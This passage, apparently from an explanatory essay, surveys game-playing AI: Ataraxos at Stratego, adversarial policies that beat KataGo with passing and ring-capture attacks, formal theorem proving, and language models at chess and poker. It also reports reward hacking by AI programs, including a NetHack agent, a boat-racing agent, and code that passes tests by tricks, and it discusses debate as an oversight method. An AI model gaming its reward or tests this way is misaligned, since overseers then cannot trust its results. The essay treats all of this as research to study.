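| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
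| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated cost | $3–4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

The difference in cost, a factor of roughly 400 to 550, exaggerates the improvement in method. DeepNash used an older generation of chips, and Ataraxos's researchers wrote a GPU simulator that runs about 10 million moves per second. The $8,000 also covers only the final training run, not salaries or the experiments that led to it. But Ataraxos needed only about a thirtieth of the games, which neither the chips nor the simulator explains.

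DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever the match needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The closest comparison is between their world championship demonstrations, where DeepNash won 68% of its games in 2023 and Ataraxos won 95% in 2025. They faced different opponents, so the comparison is rough.

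### Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The researchers applied the same methods to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, each player has only eight pieces, and luck and bluffing matter more. Before the belief network was ready, Ataraxos played 50 games without search against each of three players who had won the Barrage world championship twice. It beat Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world, with 29 wins, 17 losses and 4 draws, and Sébastien Crot, ranked third, with 36 wins, 12 losses and 2 draws. Against Niemeijer, who also ranked first in Barrage, it had 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws, a margin that could easily be due to luck.

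Niemeijer then played 50 games against the version with search, which won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. A program only as strong as he is would do this well in about 1 of 100 such 50-game matches. He had also had a chance to study the setups, because both versions used the same setup network. The result supports the claim that Ataraxos is superhuman at Barrage, though its lead over Niemeijer looks smaller than in the full game.

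In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in the right order. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and the highest possible score is 25. Ataraxos set records with every number of players. With five, copies of Ataraxos got a perfect score in 27% of games without search and 58% when all of them searched. With two, it needed about a hundredth of the computation of the previous best program. But the copies had learned to cooperate only with each other, like the self-play programs in Overcooked, so the records are weak evidence of how well Ataraxos would play with a human partner.

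Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two. Ataraxos beat the two leading programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, over 10,000 deals each, with the sides swapping roles. Search helped most when Ataraxos played as the team of two, probably because it helped the two players coordinate. Ataraxos did not play against people in either Hanabi or dou dizhu, so these results don't show that it is superhuman at them.

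### Generals.io

Ataraxos trains with a regularised policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods are general-purpose algorithms that increase the probability of moves that turned out well. According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat them in games of hidden information. A team in Prague that included two of DeepStack's developers has since used a similar method in a very different game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the team's program became superhuman after seven days of training on four GPUs. At the price per GPU-hour implied by Ataraxos's cost, that training would cost roughly $2,000.

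Generals.io is an online war game played on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, and both move simultaneously every half second. Each tries to find and capture the other's general. The program learned only from wins and losses. Because random play hardly ever captures a distant general, training began with the generals a few cells apart and gradually moved them to their normal distance.

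Over two months on the public ladder, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is overwhelming, but the second is less certain, since a program no stronger than its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Players also have only half a second per turn, so the program's lead may partly reflect speed. Stratego is a better test of judgement, because Niemeijer had minutes to spare.

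Straka and colleagues then varied parts of the training to find out which mattered:

- **Averaging.** The program plays with an average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. After the early rounds, this average was always stronger than the latest network, by 65 Elo points on average and by 32 at the end.
- **Filtering.** As in Ataraxos, they trained on only the moves with the largest advantage. After 24 hours, programs trained this way were 150 to 250 points stronger than those trained on every move, but only because each round took less time. For the same amount of play, they learned about equally fast, whereas Ataraxos also learned more from each game.
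- **Extra rewards.** Rewarding progress during the game, as well as winning, gave a lead of 150 points after 24 hours. The lead shrank to 90 points after 48 hours.
- **Schedules.** Three ways of reducing the learning rate and the regularisation worked about equally well. Sokota and colleagues had found their schedule crucial, but all three alternatives also reduced both quantities over time, and Straka and colleagues ran each only once.

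Unlike Ataraxos, the Generals.io program has no belief network and doesn't search. Yet one part of its network appears to have learned to estimate where the enemy general is. After the two armies had met but before the general was visible, this part focused most strongly on the correct 3×3 block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the program uses the estimate to choose its moves.

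## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Match results show how a program does against opponents who are trying to play well, but an opponent that looks only for the program's worst mistakes can do much better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo, which was using enough search to play well above human strength, even though beginners can beat the attacker.

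### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker trained much as KataGo did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers let it query KataGo's network about any position but gave it no access to the weights.

An ordinary tree search assumes the opponent chooses moves as the program would. The attacker's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Suppose a move loses to the correct reply but wins if KataGo blunders, and KataGo's network gives the blunder a probability of 98%. A search that assumes the correct reply puts the move's chance of winning near 0%, while the attacker's search puts it at 98%.

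These predictions are less accurate when KataGo itself searches, because its moves then differ from the moves its network alone would favour. Simulating KataGo's whole search at each of its turns would fix this, but it would multiply the attacker's computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search, so the main attacker doesn't do this.

An attacking network that starts from random play would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo, which the project keeps in a public archive. They moved on to a later version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the latest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps from 1 visit per move to 131,072.

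Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. At $2 per hour, that would cost roughly $107,000. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the share at 10%, because they estimate that training KataGo took more computation. The attacker played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

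### The passing trick

Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional.

This attacker secures one corner and scatters a few hopeless stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. It then passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Under the usual scoring rules for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

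KataGo lost under the rules it was supposed to follow, since it had trained on the computer rules and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play. Some people suggested that it was only playing in a human-like way, because human players would have removed the hopeless stones and given it the game. The trick matters little in practice because it stopped working once KataGo examined 32 positions per move.

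The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The passing attacker lost every game against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness, because in some Go positions whichever side moves first loses stones and should pass instead. Another attacker learned to steer the patched program into such positions.

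### A ring of stones

When the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, it discovered what they call the cyclic attack. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and players call the empty points next to the group its liberties. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up in a ring.
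3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo often plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began the small group at move 20 and the outer encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. In such games, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

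The table shows how often the attack worked against KataGo without the passing patch. The attacker examined 600 positions per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 58% to 84%. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

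Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and that at 512 it rates more than 600 points above the best human. These estimates rest on a chain of results that starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and continues through matches between programs. Chained ratings can mislead, as the attack shows, but at 4,096 visits and above, KataGo's estimated lead is large enough that it would still be superhuman if the estimate were far off.

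### How far search protects KataGo

More search helps. Wang and colleagues picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But those positions came from games against an earlier attacker. The fully trained attacker could capture the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for the earlier one, so KataGo has to look further ahead to find the danger. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

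The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero was more sensitive to search, winning 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Nobody had tested that version of AlphaZero against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from other programs' results. Depending on which results they used, their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly above Lee Sedol. The attack on KataGo is therefore much better evidence that a clearly superhuman program can have this kind of weakness.

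### An attacker that loses to beginners

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team then let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games the attacker still searched as if its opponent were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

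The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Under the Elo formula, scoring 97.3% against KataGo implies a lead of more than 600 points, which would make the attacker far stronger than any human. Its rank on KGS shows that this estimate is badly wrong. The attacker's losses to amateurs also rule out the explanation that the researchers had trained a better Go program than KataGo.

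The attack sometimes works on other programs too. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. These win rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win no games against either program.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against its top-ranked KataGo bot, which had no connection with the researchers. He also won when he gave it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. With the same method, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since beaten FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

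### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that learns by self-play trains only on positions that its own play reaches. If its network wrongly evaluates large rings as safe, the program rarely attacks them in training, so it rarely plays the games that would correct the mistake. Some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent could exploit, but KataGo's training is not guaranteed to do so.

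In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu explained why the mistake involves rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a chain has five liberties, the total reaches five at the far end. But if the ends join to make a ring, the total can go round again and grow to 10 and then 15, so the network treats a group in danger as safe.

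Correct counting would need a more complicated method. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so the network had little to gain from learning that method. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Some evidence links the error to the ring of stones. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring often corrects KataGo's evaluation, even when the small group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, though the error may begin in earlier layers.

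Ladders, like rings, have exposed a gap of this kind. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled this capturing pattern, which beginners learn.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

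Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on newer versions, along with two others. The table gives their main results.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's training computation, compared with the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
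| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

**Training on attack positions.** KataGo's own defence cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. Further training of the attacker raised it back up to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The retrained attacker sets up a larger, more elongated ring. Its win rate depends on how much KataGo searches, as the table shows.

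Another attacker found a different weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo unnecessarily lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The superko rule forbids that recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake although it trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

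Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders beat the final one in 81% of games at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final defender.

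This defence did make the attack harder. The same new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better against a searching opponent, but it had used about five times as much computation. The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The version from before the nine rounds beat the final defender in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The rules of Go don't require this trade-off, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

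Convolutional networks might have caused the problem, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The cyclic attacker, after further training, beat it in 78% of games. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

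The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network. Wu's point about the rarity of rings in training could still explain the weakness, because the transformer also learned from self-play. But the 78% doesn't show that the transformer was easy to attack, because the researchers trained it only briefly and the attacker used almost five times as much computation.

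All three defended programs remained vulnerable to some form of the cyclic attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its research, KataGo's developer pointed out that the new attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer still target rings. These attacks look to a person like minor variations, and an amateur can stop them by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The defenders learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

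Tseng and colleagues think that a program might eventually learn that rule from a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Methods that find mistakes with less computation might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which, without training an opponent, searches for situations that a program handles badly.

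### A league of exploiters

Wang and colleagues suggest another possible remedy: training against a population of opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and DeepMind then trained it in a league that also included frozen copies of earlier versions and programs called exploiters.

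Some exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main programs, and others for weaknesses shared across the league. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general. If it found one strategy that beat a main program, that program had to learn to counter it. The main programs also kept playing old opponents, which made them less likely to forget how to counter earlier strategies.

In 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the public ladder, with all three of the game's factions, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best people, or how it would do against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it. KataGo's nine-round defence, a simpler version of AlphaStar's training with one attacker at a time, failed against such an attacker.

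OpenAI Five, which played the five-against-five video game Dota 2, shows that people can sometimes find a program's weaknesses without training another program to attack it. It learned mainly by playing against itself, with some games against earlier versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a restricted version of the game.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for a few days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games and lost 42. A few teams found strategies that beat it more than once. The program did not learn during these games, so a strategy that worked once could work again. The champions, OG, had played only two games against it, while thousands of teams could now try unusual ideas and share what worked. The program had beaten the champions and won almost all its public games, but it still had weaknesses that determined players could find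 within days.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced new versions and networks in 2025, and the program has since added support for transformers. Their results therefore don't show whether a newly trained attacker would still beat the current program, or how much computation it would need.

Newer evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength comes from three games it played in Seoul in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with two stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of this handicap at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game after a mistake in a winning position, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

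The result surprised many people. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that experts had said even one win would be a success for Shin, and that some analysts thought he might need six handicap stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months. The reports describe ordinary play, including a long opening sequence and a fight in the centre, and do not mention the cyclic attack.

Three games are too few to show how large a handicap would make Shin and KataGo equal, and Shin said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, so the result may understate how much stronger it is in an even game. Ordinary chess engines have the same problem when they give odds. Before the match, Shin said that beating an AI on even terms was currently impossible, according to International Business Times'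 *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which appeared soon after the cyclic attack became known, argues that people had declared victory for the machines too early. It compares the attack to preparing for a chess game. If someone beats Magnus Carlsen with an opening line that a computer found, the win still counts, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever that knowledge came from.

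One commenter replied that the computation behind the attack was far beyond normal preparation. If a challenger could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be hard to say who had really beaten him. The comparison is reasonable, since the attacker would have made tens of billions of queries if each of its million training games included 100 of its own moves and each search queried KataGo's network a few hundred times. Nobody has studied a human champion like that, so we can't rule out a comparable weakness in people.

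But the computation was needed only to find the attack. Pelrine learned it from game records and used it to beat programs that the attacker had never trained against. The essay also expresses doubt that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. He seems unlikely to have one, but a human champion can also learn from a loss. Someone who lost a large ring of stones in one game would watch for the same attack in the next, while a program that is no longer being trained can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

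Others say that KataGo is superhuman on average but poor in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues turn this into a test by calling a program "human-robust" if at no point in a game could a person of ordinary skill take over and, without knowing what happens next, consistently get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over before the ring was lost would almost always save it. A program can lose to a stronger player and still pass, as long as it doesn't lose through mistakes that ordinary players would avoid.

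Both sides are partly right, because the usual meaning of "superhuman" doesn't specify what the human knows about the program. KataGo is stronger than the best players when they play ordinary Go. But preparation is a normal part of competition, and Pelrine won his 14 games under standard conditions on a public server. The 2022 version of KataGo was therefore superhuman only against people who didn't know the attack.

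## From games to mathematics, code and other tasks

Although attackers found gaps in KataGo's play, Go is close to an ideal subject for machine learning. Few other tasks share all four of its advantages: exact simulation that takes little compute, a clear result, unlimited practice and, in self-play, an opponent that improves as fast as the learner.

| Task | Exact, cheap simulation | Clear result | Unlimited practice | Well-matched opponent |
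|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written | If someone supplies problems | No |
| Programs with automatic tests | Mostly | Only as good as the tests | If someone supplies tasks | No |
| Treating patients | No | Slow and often disputed | No | No |

### A proof checker as referee

Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user builds a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that each carry out one step. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than n, one can let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This leaves two goals, to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. Lean updates the list of goals after every tactic, and its core program checks the finished proof.

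Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which plays the same role as AlphaZero's. Given the current goals, the network proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean, and the network learns from the attempts that succeed.

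AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it applies, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, but the value depends only on the part with the longest proof. When one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the state is worth −5, not −8. This encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

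AlphaZero could reach all the positions it needed by playing from the start of the game. Proofs have no common starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. A language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

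Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof also relied on human work. Before self-training, its network learned from 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs. The main training then took 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. It generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns by trying to prove them. The table shows how its results improved with more computation per problem. The last two rows include this extra training.

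| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Past Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad is the leading contest for school students, and the Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates. The Olympiad figures exclude geometry problems. From the first row to the last, computation increases 360,000-fold, while the share of Olympiad problems solved less than doubles.

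At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July, and Nature published the full method in November 2025.

AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of its three solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past Olympiads, where it solved 20% of combinatorics problems but more than 70% of problems in algebra and number theory.

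Later systems have done better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, and a third system, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced formal versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

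A proof checker such as Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A referee in Go doesn't have this limitation. Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones, and no checker can determine whether a new concept is worth having.

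### Learning from answers a program can check

Language models can also learn mathematics and programming without a formal language. The model writes several solutions to a problem. A program then compares the final answers with the known answer, or runs the code against tests. Training makes the successful solutions more likely.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. A common form of training changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its difference from the average. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of $p$, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p = 1/2$.

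In self-play, a program stays near that point automatically because its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A fixed collection of problems doesn't adjust to the model, so as the model improves, more of them become too easy to teach it anything, while the hardest may remain too hard for it to solve.

As in self-play, a model trained this way learns from its own attempts and can find methods that nobody has shown it. But someone has to supply the problems. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, distinguish this kind of training from methods in which a model also sets its own tasks. One of their examples of such methods is Absolute Zero, a system that invents small programming exercises, solves them and checks the results by running the code. It receives more reward for setting exercises that it sometimes fails, which partly replaces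 the well-matched opponent in self-play.

Weston and Foerster list different unsolved problems for the two approaches. With fixed rewards, the model may exploit faults in the scoring, or its reasoning may become too hard for people to follow. When the model sets its own tasks, the tasks may be wrong or too similar, and skill at them may not carry over to real work.

The results are nevertheless impressive. Hubert and colleagues credit this approach with reaching gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems whose answers a program can check. The company also calls the model state of the art in software engineering, where results are harder to verify. Contest problems come with thorough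 tests, but tests for ordinary software cover only the cases somebody thought of and rarely show whether the code is secure or easy to change.

### How language models play chess and poker

If general ability made a model strong at every game, a model that solves hard mathematics problems should also play chess well without special training. Public matches between language models are a rough test of this. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 went unbeaten in the first large chess tournament between such models, held in 2025, and defeated xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

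*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test on Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions. The models were available in February 2026, and each pair played 40 games of chess. They received the position and the previous moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and could not use other software. A model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game.

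Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second at chess. Evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish showed most models roughly level in the opening and further apart in the middlegame. The weaker models also proposed more illegal moves as the games went on. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, compares the models' play to human play because their written reasoning mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This is weak evidence, since a model can write sensible reasons without having used them to choose its move.

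The tournament ratings set the lowest-rated model at zero, so they can't be compared with human ratings. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Over 20 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro played about evenly against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,200, the strength of a very good club player. But it chose from a list of moves Stockfish supplied, which ruled out illegal moves and probably many blunders. With the same help, DeepSeek V3.2 did little better than a player choosing at random against an opponent rated 1,320.

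*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that full-strength Stockfish has a rating of 3,652 on one list of engines. It also reports that a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind language models, reached 2,895 in fast games on Lichess without search, after training only on chess. General language models' weakness at chess therefore seems to come mainly from a lack of chess training, not from the type of network.

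Poker produced a very different ranking. In *Game Arena*, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, with every deal played twice so that both models held both sets of cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models against a program that is designed to approximate an equilibrium and belongs to GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training. The program beat Slumbot, one of the older programs with large weaknesses, by 194 mbb per hand, but the paper reports no match against professionals.

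| Model | Chess rating in *Game Arena* | Poker in *Game Arena* (mbb per hand) | Poker against GTO Wizard's program (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −152 | −301 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +297 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 | – |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 | −600 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 | −223 |
| GPT-5.3 | – | – | −160 |

The best chess player in the table lost money at poker, and GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand. Grok 4 had a good average, but it depended on large wins in a few matches, and Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Against GTO Wizard's program, it lost about as much as a player who always folds.

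GPT-5.3 had the best result against GTO Wizard's program, but it still lost three times as fast as a strong professional expects to win. It misread whether its own two cards were of the same suit in about 2% of hands. It re-raised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know what it held. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so a program that did could probably win much more from GPT-5.3.

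Progress has still been fast. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 1,362 mbb per hand to the same program. Both poker tests predate GPT-6 Astra. A general model also doesn't need to be good at a game if it can use software that is. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that language models relied on crude rules of thumb and sometimes made moves that contradicted their own reasoning, but played far better when they could use a poker solver.

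Newer models have done well at learning unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The games are single-player, so they don't show how Astra would do against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

### When the score is not the goal

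In chess, the score is the goal, so a strange way of winning still counts. In most other tasks, the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a program that searches widely for high scores may find ways to get them without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both brilliant moves and such exploits, because it rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

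In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained a program to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, and rewarded it for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program learned to kill and eat a creature whose flesh makes the player's character hallucinate. The game then displays monsters as other characters, and the program collected its reward when a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. It did this when the researchers combined the reward for reaching the Oracle with a second reward for generally sensible play, but neither reward led to this behaviour on its own.

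*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an older example from a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their program instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

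More search does not remove the problem. Suppose that out of every million programs a model might write, one solves the task and ten pass the tests by some trick. A search through ten programs will probably find none that pass. Extending it to ten million will almost certainly find some, but about ten in eleven of those will use a trick. The remedy is a better test, which requires someone to know what to test for.

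Even a proof checker needs this kind of care. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets a user skip part of a proof and fill it in later. AlphaProof's developers had to reject tactics that used it, and they hid a similar placeholder that their own software needed. Otherwise, a placeholder alone would have counted as a proof of any theorem.

The tricks are much harder to anticipate outside formal systems. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter, so it hides everything in the wrong cupboards. A person who opened the cupboards would notice, but it is harder to check the work of an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Two safety proposals address this problem with ideas from game-playing programs.

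### Debate as a zero-sum game

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The AIs take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which AI gave more true and useful information. The debate is a zero-sum game, so the AIs can train by self-play. Irving et al. hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honest argument the best strategy.

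A debate can let the judge settle questions that are too large to check in full. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, and the debaters disagree about the result. The judge asks both for the value after 500,000 steps. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. After 20 such questions, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it by hand.

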